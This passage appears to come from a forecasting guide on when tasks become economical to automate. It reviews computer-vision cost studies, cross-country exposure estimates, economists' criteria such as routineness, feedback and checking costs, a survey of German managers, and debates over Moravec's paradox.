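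This makes near-perfect accuracy very expensive. On the fitted curve, a small model trained on 25,000 images saves 80% of the labour in a two-category task, compared with doing it without error. Using four times as many images, five times as many steps and a model 20 times the size raises this to 91%. Training cost is proportional to steps multiplied by model size, so it rises a hundredfold for a gain of 11 percentage points. With 500 categories, the same changes raise the saving from 35% to 75%, so the extra spending is easier to justify.

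### Converting accuracy into labour saved

Li and colleagues needed a way to turn accuracy into hours of work. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log n when there are n equally likely answers. Their formula for the labour saved is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

with a maximum of 1. H_task is the uncertainty before anyone has looked, and H_req is the small amount that remains in work of acceptable quality.

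A hypothetical warehouse worker sorts returned parts into eight equally likely bins, with no errors allowed. Finding the right bin takes three yes-or-no decisions, since each one halves the possibilities. If a vision system narrows the choice to two bins, the worker has one decision left, and the system has saved two thirds of the labour.

The formula assumes that working time is proportional to uncertainty. Li and colleagues support this mainly with psychology experiments, including two from the early 1950s in which people's reaction times rose in proportion to the entropy of a choice. This is weak evidence for jobs where handling the object takes most of the time. If the worker has to pick up the part and turn it over to make the last decision, the system may save much less than two thirds. Li and colleagues also mention a field experiment in which AI predictions did not always make radiologists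 more accurate.

### No automation, partial automation and full automation

In this model, each reduction in uncertainty saves the same amount of labour, but each costs more than the last. The firm therefore ends up in one of three positions:

- **No automation.** The system costs more than it saves at every level of accuracy, usually because of the fixed engineering cost.
- **Partial automation.** A cheap, fairly accurate system pays, but further improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. The firm stops there and people do the rest.
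- **Full automation.** Improvement keeps paying until the system reaches the required standard.

Li and colleagues calculated which of these was cheapest for 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 people about typical error rates and how often workers do each task. The paper calls them domain experts, but the researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and took their word that they knew the work. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements and categories each task involved, and five researchers checked its answers. Engineering came to about $3.49 million per system over five years.

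The results, as shares of the pay for work that computer vision could in principle do, were:

| Who uses each system | Saved by partial automation | Saved by full automation | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

For firms acting alone, only about 11% of the exposed pay is worth automating. Sharing within narrow industry groups raises that figure to 96.7%. Even with economy-wide sharing, the savings stay below 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

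Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run and need not lead to full automation. Their firm-level figures support this, but in their economy-wide figures almost all the partial automation becomes full automation once enough users share the cost. How long people keep a role in these tasks therefore depends heavily on whether one supplier can serve many firms, as companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with language models.

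The number of categories in a task also affects how much of it pays to automate. With sharing inside an industry group, full automation is the cheapest choice for nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, whose tasks each involve only a few categories. Only partial automation pays for zoologists who classify animals into about 260 kinds.

The 23% from 2024 and the 11% from 2026 were calculated differently, so the drop doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. Svanberg and colleagues counted all the pay for a task once automating it was worthwhile, whereas Li and colleagues counted only the labour saved. The newer calculation also uses higher costs and a stricter quality bar, the typical worker's error rate instead of the worst acceptable one.

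When partial automation is the cheapest option, the forecaster should split the task. If software clears the easy X-ray images at an airport and a person examines the doubtful ones, the forecaster should list "clear the easy images" and "judge the doubtful images" separately, each with its own hours.

### How the answer changes between countries

S depends on wages, so the same task can satisfy the inequality in one country and fail it in another. Suppose the bakers earned a tenth as much. The bakery would save about $1,400 a year, but its camera and running costs would still be $1,600 if it paid the same prices for equipment. It would lose money even if the software were free, so sharing the software's cost would not help.

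Local conditions affect the other terms. A firm that already keeps digital records spends less on installation than one that works on paper, and unreliable electricity raises the running cost. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) tried to estimate such differences for 18,797 O*NET tasks in 124 economies. They used a language model to assess whether current technology could credibly take over or reorganise a substantial part of the labour in each task under each country's conditions. This is still a measure of exposure and includes tools that only assist workers, but it accounts for local feasibility.

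In the October 2026 revision, the share of exposed tasks runs from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Garg and colleagues also tested applying the American labels everywhere. In low-income economies, 43.2% of those labels were "exposed" when the local label was not, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. A forecast for Malawi based on US data would therefore count many tasks as ready for automation when local firms have no reason to automate them.

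The kind of automation also differs. In low-income countries, software that follows fixed rules would automate more than half of the exposed tasks, and machines that do physical work would automate only about 5%. In high-income countries, each would automate about a quarter.

Exposure rises with income per head, which fits the argument about wages, although Garg and colleagues don't isolate the effect of wages. China ranks highest, so income isn't the only influence. They suggest that machinery, digital records and connected systems make automation easier, and that reliance on local knowledge and trusted relationships makes it harder. They drew these explanations from the reasons the language model gave for its labels, so the explanations may repeat common beliefs about rich and poor countries.

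The labels have better support. Garg and colleagues used them to predict how advanced firms' technology was in countries they had not used to fit the model. The country-specific labels predicted this better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries. The labels can therefore help spot where an American estimate is likely to fail, but they can't replace local prices in the inequality.

### Laboratory work and other rarely repeated tasks

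Sharing helps when many people do the same task, but laboratory work includes many procedures that hardly anyone repeats. In a blog post on laboratory automation, the biologist Carroll recalls cycling to a shop for a fresh coconut during a PhD, cracking it open in the laboratory and filtering the water for an experiment. The coconut had to be fresh because its water contains plant hormones that help cells regrow their walls, and industrial processing destroys this effect. A machine could no doubt crack coconuts, but nobody would develop one for a single experiment.

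Each procedure like this has its own fixed cost. A laboratory might have 500 procedures, each of which takes 20 hours a year at $50 an hour, or $1,000 a year in labour. If the special equipment for each procedure costs $50,000 and lasts five years, it costs $10,000 a year, ten times as much as the labour it replaces. The laboratory would turn down all 500 machines, even though it spends $500,000 a year on the labour.

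General-purpose robots could reverse all 500 decisions at once. If the robots cost $150,000 a year and teaching them cost another $200 a year per procedure, the total would be $250,000, half the current wage bill. If the backlog reply is right, we should expect this kind of change.

Carroll predicts the order in which laboratories will automate their procedures but gives no dates. Laboratories have already automated procedures they run in enormous numbers, such as copying genes, partly because machines keep the runs consistent. Carroll expects automation to continue one procedure at a time, in order of value, and to reach most of the rare ones only when machines can also do skilled work in general, such as plumbing. This is one scientist's opinion, without cost figures. If Carroll is right, many rare procedures are unprofitable to automate with special equipment and also require research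 into general-purpose robots. A forecaster should record both obstacles, because a fall in the price of existing equipment would lead laboratories to automate few of these procedures, while a capable general-purpose robot could automate most of them.

### Tasks that the test cannot price

The inequality can be used only if somebody knows how to build the system, because otherwise D is undefined. Researchers can fit a cost curve to known methods and extend it to any accuracy, but the curve may then give a cost for a system that nobody can build.

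Both vision studies run this risk. Svanberg and colleagues used a cost model with no data on systems with more than 95% accuracy, but around 40% of the vision tasks needed more than that. They tried other published curves and said the choice of curve could change the estimates substantially.

In the equation that Li and colleagues fitted, the constant G would be positive if some uncertainty remained however much data and training a model had. Their estimate is −0.30, with a wide margin of error. For a two-category task, the curve therefore reaches perfect certainty somewhere in the low millions of images, given enough training and a large enough model. Their experiments on such tasks used at most 2,600 images, and they warn against extending the curve far beyond the range they tested. The finding that 99.6% of exposed pay is worth automating with enough sharing partly reflects a curve that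 allows any accuracy to be reached with enough spending, so it is weak evidence that none of the 420 tasks is research-bound.

A forecaster can look for the problem by checking how errors fall as the training data grow. Suppose the bakery needs an error rate of 1%, and a trial system's error rate falls from 10% to 8% and then to 6.4% as its developers double the data twice. Each doubling removes a fifth of the errors. At that rate, reaching 1% would take about 1,300 times the original data, which could be bought, though perhaps at a hopelessly high price. Suppose instead that three doublings take the rate from 10% to 8%, then 7.2%, then 6.9%. The improvements are shrinking so fast that the rate will level off at about 6.7%, and more data of the same kind won't bring it to 1%.

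A plateau can have causes that don't require research to fix. The people who labelled the images may disagree about what counts as spoiled, in which case clearer instructions could help. Early spoilage may also have a smell but no visible sign, in which case an existing type of gas sensor might solve the problem. One useful check is to give experienced bakers the same photographs the system receives. If they can't reach 1% either, the photographs probably lack the necessary information. If the bakers succeed but the system stays near 7% even with better labels, a larger model and other known methods, the task probably needs a new method. The forecaster should then leave D blank and treat the task as research-bound, because any figure would be a guess about something not yet invented.

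## Criteria from economics: rules, feedback and checking

When no known method brings a task up to its quality bar, a forecaster has no price to compare with the wage and can judge how far off a method might be only from the nature of the work. Economists have proposed questions for this purpose since 2003. The oldest dates from when computers did little except what programmers had spelled out, and the newest from when language models could already draft many office documents. A task that fails an old question may therefore have been beyond only the machines of that time.

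### Can someone write the work down as rules?

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a programmer could state its steps explicitly. Computers of that period followed instructions, so if nobody could write the instructions for a task, nobody could automate it. Calculating a payroll is routine because the hours, pay rates and tax rules are all on paper, and firms automated it decades ago.

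A task is "routine" in this sense if someone can write out the steps, whether or not it is repetitive or easy. A hairdresser may cut 40 fringes a week, but the work isn't routine because nobody can write out the scissor movements for every head of hair. Some routine calculations are too hard for most people. Autor, Levy and Murnane counted record-keeping as routine, and medical diagnosis and legal writing as non-routine.

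In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor explained why so many ordinary tasks fail the rules question. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't state it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made this point in 1966. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for instance, but couldn't explain how. Autor described two ways round the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a few rules are enough, or have a machine infer the rule from examples.

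If someone can write a task down as rules, known methods can almost certainly do it, and only the cost remains to be checked. Because of machine learning, the lack of such rules is much weaker evidence than it was in 2003 that known methods can't do the task.

Written procedures can also depend on tacit knowledge. An accounts manual may tell staff to query any invoice that "looks unusual", but two clerks may disagree about which invoices do. A forecaster can test for this by giving the manual and 50 past cases to several people who have never done the job. If they mostly reach the same answers as experienced staff, the manual contains the rules; otherwise, the experienced staff are using knowledge that the manual leaves out.

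### Does it need dexterity, originality or social skill?

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from the other end. They assumed that machine learning would spread to most tasks with enough data and looked for what would still stop engineers. They named three "engineering bottlenecks", each of which they measured with O*NET's ratings of occupations:

- perception and manipulation, which includes finger dexterity and working in cramped spaces
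- creative intelligence, which includes originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence, which includes negotiation, persuasion and caring for others

The three bottleneck abilities are a good way to distinguish calming a frightened patient before an operation from entering invoices, which requires none of them. To calm the patient, a nurse has to notice what the patient is afraid of and respond to it, and records of past cases capture little of that.

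The bottlenecks rest on different reasoning, so a forecaster should consider them separately. Frey and Osborne thought the main difficulty with originality was stating what makes a new work good clearly enough to put it in a program. This is the rules question again, and it has the same weakness, since language models learned to write passable short stories from examples even though nobody has written down what makes one good. Dexterity is a different kind of obstacle because a machine has to move real objects, so better software may not be enough.

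Tasks that require social skill sometimes depend on people's preference for a human as well as on ability. Some patients may want a human nurse however well a machine could talk to them. Neither research nor a lower price would remove that obstacle, so the forecaster should include the preference in the task description as part of the output.

### Can a machine learn it from examples?

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, scored O*NET tasks on their suitability for machine learning. They drew their scoring questions from an earlier article by Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, whose main criteria come down to these:

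- Does the task turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs?
- Do large sets of examples exist, or could someone create them?
- Is there clear feedback, with goals that people can measure?
- Can the machine do without long chains of reasoning and background knowledge?
- Can it do without explaining its decisions?
- Can users tolerate some errors?
- Does the right answer stay the same for long enough to learn it?
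- Can the machine do without special dexterity or mobility?

Spotting fraudulent card payments meets most of these criteria. A bank has millions of past payments, customers' complaints show which were fraudulent, and a false alarm may require only a phone call. The task scores poorly on stability because thieves change their methods, which adds to the yearly maintenance cost but doesn't require new research.

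In 2018, developers usually trained a separate system for each task on examples of that task. Language models have a lot of background knowledge and can often do a task after seeing a few examples, or none. This makes some of the questions less useful for judging whether a task can be automated. In particular, a task without its own large data set is now a better prospect for automation.

Tolerance for error and the need for explanations belong to the quality bar because they describe what users will accept. The questions about examples and feedback concern what a machine can learn. If the quality bar already includes a strict limit on errors, a forecaster shouldn't also rate the task as harder to automate because users tolerate few errors.

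### Can people see whether it succeeded?

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) classifies tasks mainly by the feedback they provide. An easy-to-learn task has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. A hard-to-learn task depends on many features of the context and has no objective measure of success to learn from. Reading the postcode on a parcel is easy to learn because the parcel either arrives or comes back, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the machine read the characters correctly.

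Acemoglu's example of a hard task, as MIT Sloan reports it, is diagnosing a persistent cough. If a patient has been coughing for two months, the cause could be asthma, acid reflux, a blood pressure drug, an infection that is slow to clear or, rarely, lung cancer. The doctor needs to know, among other things, whether the patient smokes, which medicines she takes and what she breathes in at work.

How much each of these facts matters also depends on the others, which Acemoglu's condition about a simple link rules out. A new medicine matters more if the cough began a week after the first dose, and less if the whole family is coughing. A system would have 20 effects to learn if 20 yes-or-no facts each pushed the diagnosis in a fixed direction. But if the effect of any fact could depend on any combination of the others, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and most would appear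 in very few medical records or none.

The clinic also lacks a clear measure of success. The doctor suspects asthma and prescribes an inhaler, and three weeks later the cough has gone. The inhaler may have cured it, or an infection may have cleared up by itself. Another patient never comes back, and the clinic doesn't find out whether she recovered or went to a different doctor. The records show what doctors concluded but contain little evidence of whether they were right. Acemoglu says that most learning in hard tasks comes from the behaviour of people doing similar work. A system that learns from doctors' behaviour will pick up their shared mistakes as well as their skill.

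A task can be hard to learn without needing long research. A health service could phone every patient after three months and run trials of the common treatments. That would be slow and expensive, but it is data collection, and known methods might then be good enough for the common causes. For very rare causes, there may be too few patients anywhere for known methods to learn from, and learning from so few examples may well require a new method. The forecaster should therefore ask whether the measure of success is missing because nobody has recorded it or because nobody could.

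Acemoglu tried to sort the tasks exposed to AI in this way and put at most 73% of them in the easy class, on assumptions he calls speculative. He also warns that early evidence of AI's benefits comes from easy tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found something similar when they reviewed experiments with generative AI. They rated each task on the knowledge it required, the clarity of its goal, its dependence on other tasks and its need for context, and called it complex if it was demanding on at least three of these. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. A forecaster who applies the productivity gains from these experiments to diagnosis or strategy is extrapolating to work that the experiments mostly left out.

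### What does it cost to check the result?

Even if a machine can do a task cheaply, somebody may have to check that it did the task properly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theoretical model around the cost of this checking in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They think the division of work between machines and people now depends on what people can measure, and no longer on whether a task is routine.

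In their model, the cost of automating a task is

c_A = H / [K (A + P)]

H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private knowledge that a firm holds, such as its own records. More computing or more knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate. The cost of checking the result is

c_H = w t / E

where t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, E is the checker's experience and w is the checker's wage. Computing power doesn't appear in this equation, so checking doesn't get cheaper as computers improve.

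A task passes the test if c_A is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it and c_H is below the most that the firm is willing to spend on checking. Combining the two conditions gives four zones, shown here with an illustrative task for each:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial": writing a short function that has to pass a set of tests | "Runaway risk": writing a ten-year company strategy |
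| **Expensive to automate** | "Human artisan": mending a leaking pipe | "Pure tacit": raising a child |

The cost of checking rises in direct proportion to the time feedback takes. A compiler, which turns a program into a form the computer can run, reports an error in milliseconds, but it can take years to learn whether an investment in a new company was good. Reading the investment proposal may take only an afternoon, but Catalini and colleagues count the whole period during which an error could remain hidden, because the person who approved the investment is answerable for it throughout.

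Experienced people shorten the wait. A senior investor may see on the first page that a business plan will fail, without waiting five years for the company to close. But such people are scarce, and their pay may rise faster than their experience. Catalini and colleagues write the wage as w₀E^ζ, with ζ above 1, so that the cost of checking becomes

c_H = w₀ t E^(ζ − 1)

and goes up with experience. If ζ is 1.5, an expert with four times as much experience earns eight times the wage. The expert needs a quarter of the time but still costs twice as much per check.

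Automation could make these experts scarcer. People become good checkers partly by doing the work themselves, and in the model their experience settles at a level proportional to the time they spend practising. If machines take over half the practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves, and the cost of checking doubles at a given wage. Meanwhile, each correction a checker makes can become training data that lowers the cost of automation. A task could therefore become cheaper to automate and more expensive to check at the same time.

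One AI system can check another's work, but Catalini and colleagues object that the two may share the same blind spots. Suppose a system makes errors in 5% of cases and a checker catches 90% of them, leaving errors in 0.5% of cases. If half of the errors come from misconceptions the checker shares, and it catches none of those but still catches 90% of the rest, errors remain in 2.75% of cases.

A forecaster needs to adjust the two conditions before using them, because each covers only one cost. Suppose a firm pays a person $60 to answer a tax query. A machine can draft the answer for $1 and a specialist can check it for $65, and the firm would pay up to $80 to be sure the answer is right. Both conditions hold, yet the machine and the specialist together cost $66, which is more than the $60 for the person alone. If the firm would have paid the specialist to check the person's answer too, using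 the machine saves $59. The forecaster should therefore count only the extra checking that automation requires.

Expensive checking doesn't always prevent automation. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use machines without adequate checks when others bear most of the harm from mistakes. A high c_H is therefore better evidence that machines won't do the task reliably than that people will keep doing it. The model is purely theoretical, with no estimates of H or t for actual tasks, so it is more useful for deciding what to ask about tasks than for ranking them.

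### Entering invoices and drafting a legal argument

The questions don't always agree about a task, and the disagreements are often the most informative part. Take entering an emailed invoice into an accounts program, with no more errors than a clerk makes, and drafting a written argument in a contract dispute, good enough to file in court:

| Question | Entering an invoice | Drafting a legal argument |
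|---|---|---|
| Can someone write it down as rules? | Only partly | No |
| Does it need dexterity, originality or social skill? | No | Yes, originality and persuasion |
| Can a machine learn it from examples? | Yes | Plenty of text, but unclear feedback and long chains of reasoning |
| Can people see whether it succeeded? | Yes | Only late and unreliably |
| Is it affordable to check? | Yes | Citations are; the choice of argument may not be |

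Invoice processing almost passes the rules question. The rules for posting an amount to an account are explicit, but a clerk can find the total on an unfamiliar layout without being able to say how. Programmers used to get around this by writing a template for each supplier. A machine can now learn to find the total from examples, so the lack of an explicit rule was an obstacle only for the older method. A forecaster who answers "no" to the rules question and "yes" to the learning questions should go straight to estimating the cost of the system.

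Forecasters should also list "enter the invoice" and "approve the invoice for payment" as separate tasks. Entering an invoice is easy to learn, and anyone can confirm the figures in seconds. Approving one is harder to learn and to check. A clerk or a machine might copy every figure correctly from a fraudulent invoice, and the firm may not discover the fraud until an audit the following year.

The legal argument is cheap to automate, although the older criteria would class it as hard. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave legal writing as an example of non-routine work, and persuasion is on Frey and Osborne's list of bottlenecks. Yet language models produce legal text for almost nothing, and in the MIT survey raters accepted about half of the answers to legal tasks without edits. Nobody could write the rules for this work, but the older criteria were wrong to treat that as a reason why a machine couldn't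 produce the text.

Checking a legal argument remains difficult. A junior lawyer can look up every cited case in an hour or two, but it is much harder to establish whether the argument should have opened with a different point, because the judgment may come a year later and the client may lose for some other reason. A forecaster would therefore date these tasks separately. Machines could take over finding relevant cases, drafting the text and confirming the citations early, while choosing the line of argument and taking responsibility for it would get a later date.

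Catalini and colleagues give another reason to expect lawyers to stay involved for some time. Firms spend more on expert checking when they have to pay for mistakes, and a law firm that loses a case through a bad filing may face a claim from its client. A business that uses the same model to write its own contracts might not pay anybody to check them. The same kind of drafting could therefore stay partly automated at law firms but become fully automated, with more errors, at businesses that write their own contracts.

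### How managers respond to complex tasks

Firms decide whether to automate, so managers' beliefs about what machines can handle affect when they do. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested how much the description of a task matters to managers. Their experiment was part of a regular business survey of German firms with at least five employees, in manufacturing and in information-based industries such as software, media and tax advice. They sent questionnaires to 11,748 firms in mid-2026 and received 1,435 usable replies.

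Every manager read that the firm had a long-term need for more capacity in work that entry-level employees typically do. For 730 randomly chosen firms, the questionnaire described the tasks as standardised and clearly structured, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. For the other 705, it described them as requiring "professional judgement, contextual knowledge, and independent problem-solving", such as preparing individual recommendations or handling more complex enquiries. The managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone and how important it would be for a person to review the results.

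The average likelihood of using AI was 3.21 for standardised tasks. The complex description lowered it by 0.54 points after adjustment for differences between firms and respondents, or by 0.49 points without the adjustment. It also raised the importance of human review by 0.15 points, from an average of 4.32 that left little room for an increase. Rost and Stephany found no clear evidence that either effect varied with a firm's size, sector or previous use of AI.

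Half a point is a noticeable shift, but it doesn't divide tasks into two classes. Managers' ratings moved from slightly above the middle of the scale to slightly below it, so many would still consider AI for work that needs judgement. Experience with AI seems to matter about as much. Ratings were 0.26 points higher for each additional type of AI application a firm already used, so two of them roughly offset the effect of complexity. This doesn't show that experience causes the difference, because firms that are keen on AI may adopt more of it.

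The experiment measured what managers think they would do in an imaginary case that didn't include wages or the price of the software. It can't show whether they are right about which tasks AI can do. The complex description also combined judgement, context and problem-solving, and came with different examples. The managers might have been worried about whether AI could do the work, or about how they would know it had done it.

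Before reading the scenario, the managers had also predicted how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. About 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level staff. For experienced staff, 25% expected to hire fewer and only 10% expected to hire more, although Rost and Stephany had thought that firms would want more of them, partly to supervise AI systems. If expert checking is about to become scarce, as Catalini and colleagues predict, most of these managers hadn't yet planned for it.

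### Language models as a test of the feedback criterion

Open-ended writing looks like a counterexample to Acemoglu's criterion. Language models learned to write good letters and clear summaries, even though neither has an objective score and the right choice of words depends heavily on context. Developers trained the models to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of human text, then adjusted them towards the answers that people preferred. A forecaster in 2015 who marked "draft a reply to an unhappy customer" as hard to learn, and so expected its automation to take a long time, would have been badly wrong.

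The score used to train the models measures how closely they imitate people. It could be called objective, since each prediction of the next word was either right or wrong. But if imitation counts as feedback, every task that people have recorded in enough detail has feedback, and the criterion excludes very little.

A better defence of the criterion is that a model can write an acceptable draft without having dependable judgement. A model trained on thousands of medical articles can write a fluent letter listing the likely causes of a cough, but the letter would read just as well if the diagnosis were wrong. Choosing the actual cause in one patient depends on what happened to similar patients, which the articles may not report. Acemoglu also assumed that machines would bring some gains in hard tasks, about a quarter as large as in easy ones.

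The MIT survey's results fit this defence, since models met the lowest quality bar far more often than the highest. They don't prove it, because a strict standard is harder to meet in any task, with or without feedback. Even the highest scores show only that the work looked good to a reader who knew the job.

Much everyday writing succeeds almost entirely by looking good to a knowledgeable reader. An apology to a customer has worked if the customer finds it sincere. People can give that feedback in seconds. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which users could check at a glance. Everyday writing therefore always had a usable measure of success, even though nobody could have defined it in advance. A legal argument is different, because a client may admire a brief that fails to persuade the judge.

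A more precise question for the forecaster is whether a quick expert opinion of the work predicts how it turns out. The forecaster can sometimes answer this from past records. A law firm could take 200 old briefs, remove anything that reveals the result, and have experienced lawyers rate them. If the highly rated briefs won more often than other briefs in cases of similar strength, expert ratings can stand in for the slow feedback, and developers can use known methods to train and test a system on those ratings. If the ratings are unrelated to the results, a system trained on them will learn to write briefs that lawyers like, but the forecaster has no reason to expect it to win more cases.

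## Criteria from robotics: perception, dexterity and variety

The economists' questions are mostly about information, such as whether anyone can state the rules or measure success. In physical work, a machine may have all the information it needs and still drop a screw. Frey and Osborne listed dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, and roboticists have tried to explain why and which physical tasks it affects most.

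### Moravec's claim and his explanation

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old would be difficult or impossible. For example, in building a robot to play chess against a grandmaster, getting it to pick up a bishop is harder than getting it to choose the winning move.

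Moravec thought the reason was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold what he called a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On his account, people find walking easy because their ancestors were under pressure to do it well, and they find mathematics hard only because humans haven't had time to evolve to be good at it. Skills that evolved earlier should then be harder to reproduce in a machine.

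### Erdil's version: evolution improved the learning method

Age alone can't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) offers a more detailed account, which he calls speculative. It starts from how little information the genome can hold.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Recording the strength of each one in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, though two bits per pair would give 750. By either figure, the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't specify the strength of each connection. It has room only for the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic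 instincts. The brain has to learn the rest during a person's life.

Erdil concludes that evolution did not train the brain in the way a company trains a neural network, by adjusting the connections. Over many generations, it improved the design of the brain and the method by which the brain learns. Leading AI systems already train on far more data than a person takes in, and use at least as much computing power. Where people still do better, Erdil infers, the brain must have better algorithms. He expects this advantage to be largest for skills that meet two conditions:

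- The skill is old, because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is enormously valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory.
- Being better at the skill made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal that communicates well gains little if the others can't understand it. General reasoning is useful but too recent. Erdil also has to assume that evolution kept producing better designs. If the best possible eye or hand had evolved early on, the extra hundreds of millions of years would have added nothing.

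### Differences between people and the supply of data

Erdil uses how much people differ at a skill to estimate how much evolution improved it, since nobody can measure that directly. If a skill mattered a lot for a long time, most of the inferior versions should have died out. For genetic reasons, one person might easily be ten times as productive at mathematical research as another, but we wouldn't expect one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's. Small differences between people with the same amount of training therefore suggest that a skill will be hard to automate.

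Erdil's other predictor is how much training data exists for a task. An AI system with a worse algorithm than the brain's can make up for it by learning from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. The internet supplied enough text to do this for language. When a skill has few recorded examples, the system can't compensate this way, so automation should come later.

Erdil thinks people's intuitions about difficulty are wrong because they judge it by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Chess looks harder than walking because grandmasters are much better than most players, while nearly everybody walks well.

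In December 2024 he expected these to be automated relatively early, at least in part:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music and digital art, where buyers don't insist on a human artist
- much of the remote work of senior managers, although he expected AI to make managers more productive and not to take over their posts

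Erdil expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. A job doesn't belong in this group just because it is done in person. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but Erdil didn't think their work demands complex perception or movement.

Small differences in skill between people can also mean that a task is too simple for anyone to do much better than others. Clerks copy postcodes about equally well, and machines read postcodes too. Surgeons may differ a good deal in skill, but Erdil still expects surgery to be automated late because it requires dexterity. He treats differences between people as one signal among many, and a forecaster should probably give more weight to the supply of data, which is easier to check.

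### Schaal's scores for US tasks

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's account into scores for about 19,000 O*NET tasks. He asked three language models to rate each task from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 meaning the easiest to automate. These are some of the examples he gave them:

| Factor | Example of a 0 | Example of a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between workers with the same training | Small: drawing blood | Large: developing trading strategies |
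| Digital examples to learn from | Hardly any: adjusting machinery by feel and sound | Many: debugging software |
| Tacit knowledge | A lot: inspecting event venues | Little: typing paper forms into a spreadsheet |
| The brain's advantage over AI algorithms | Large: repairing plumbing | Minimal: writing software documentation |

Schaal averaged the four factors with equal weight, then averaged the models' answers. Core tasks count double in an occupation's score. If an occupation had one core task averaging 1.75 and one supplemental task averaging 0.25, its score would be (2 × 1.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 1.25.

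Management, science and technical occupations had the highest exposure scores on the index, and maintenance, agriculture and construction had the lowest. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers were near the top, and riggers and power-line repairers were near the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher. The index is negatively correlated with several older ones, including Frey and Osborne's.

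This ranking closely matches Erdil's lists, but Schaal had included the theory in his instructions to the models. He told them that large differences between workers suggest a task may be easier to systematise, and that tasks with significant physical manipulation should get 0 on the fourth factor, so construction was very unlikely to score well. Schaal also warns that his examples may have raised the scores for software work.

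Scores from the OpenAI and Anthropic models correlated closely, at 0.81. Scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated less closely with theirs, at 0.60 and 0.71, and were usable for only about 60% of the tasks. Gemini also rated jobs with "technician" in the title as much more exposed than the other two models did, which may explain why pharmacy technicians were among the five highest-scoring occupations.

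Schaal did not have the scores checked by hand. He cites their correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index of tasks that language models could speed up, which included a comparison of AI and human ratings. The correlation shows that the ratings are fairly consistent, but not that they predict when machines will take over a task. The ratings may also agree because language models trained on similar text rate the same work as hard. The separate scores are probably more useful than their average, since the tacit knowledge score tends to point in the opposite direction from the other three.

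### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, or the reverse, such as searching the web. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

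Ignoring tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, could create an apparent paradox where none exists. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are then easy for machines, and so are half of those that are hard for people. But a researcher who looks only at the tasks where people and machines differ will find that every task that is easy for people is hard for machines.

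Narayanan's best example against the paradox is computer vision. Researchers used to cite it as a typical "hard" problem, until performance at recognising objects rose sharply around 2012 thanks to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Most of the ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but developers lacked the computing power to make them work until graphics chips provided it. A forecaster in 2010 who expected vision to take decades because it had taken evolution so long would have been wrong almost immediately. Narayanan says a breakthrough in robotics could be just as sudden.

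Erdil could reply that evolutionary age still gave the right order. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as people do until the 2010s. However, vision's evolutionary age would not have helped anyone predict that date.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks. These programs worked when someone had specified all the rules but failed in messier situations that required common sense. Narayanan thinks it matters a lot whether a problem is closed, like chess, or open, like legal work.

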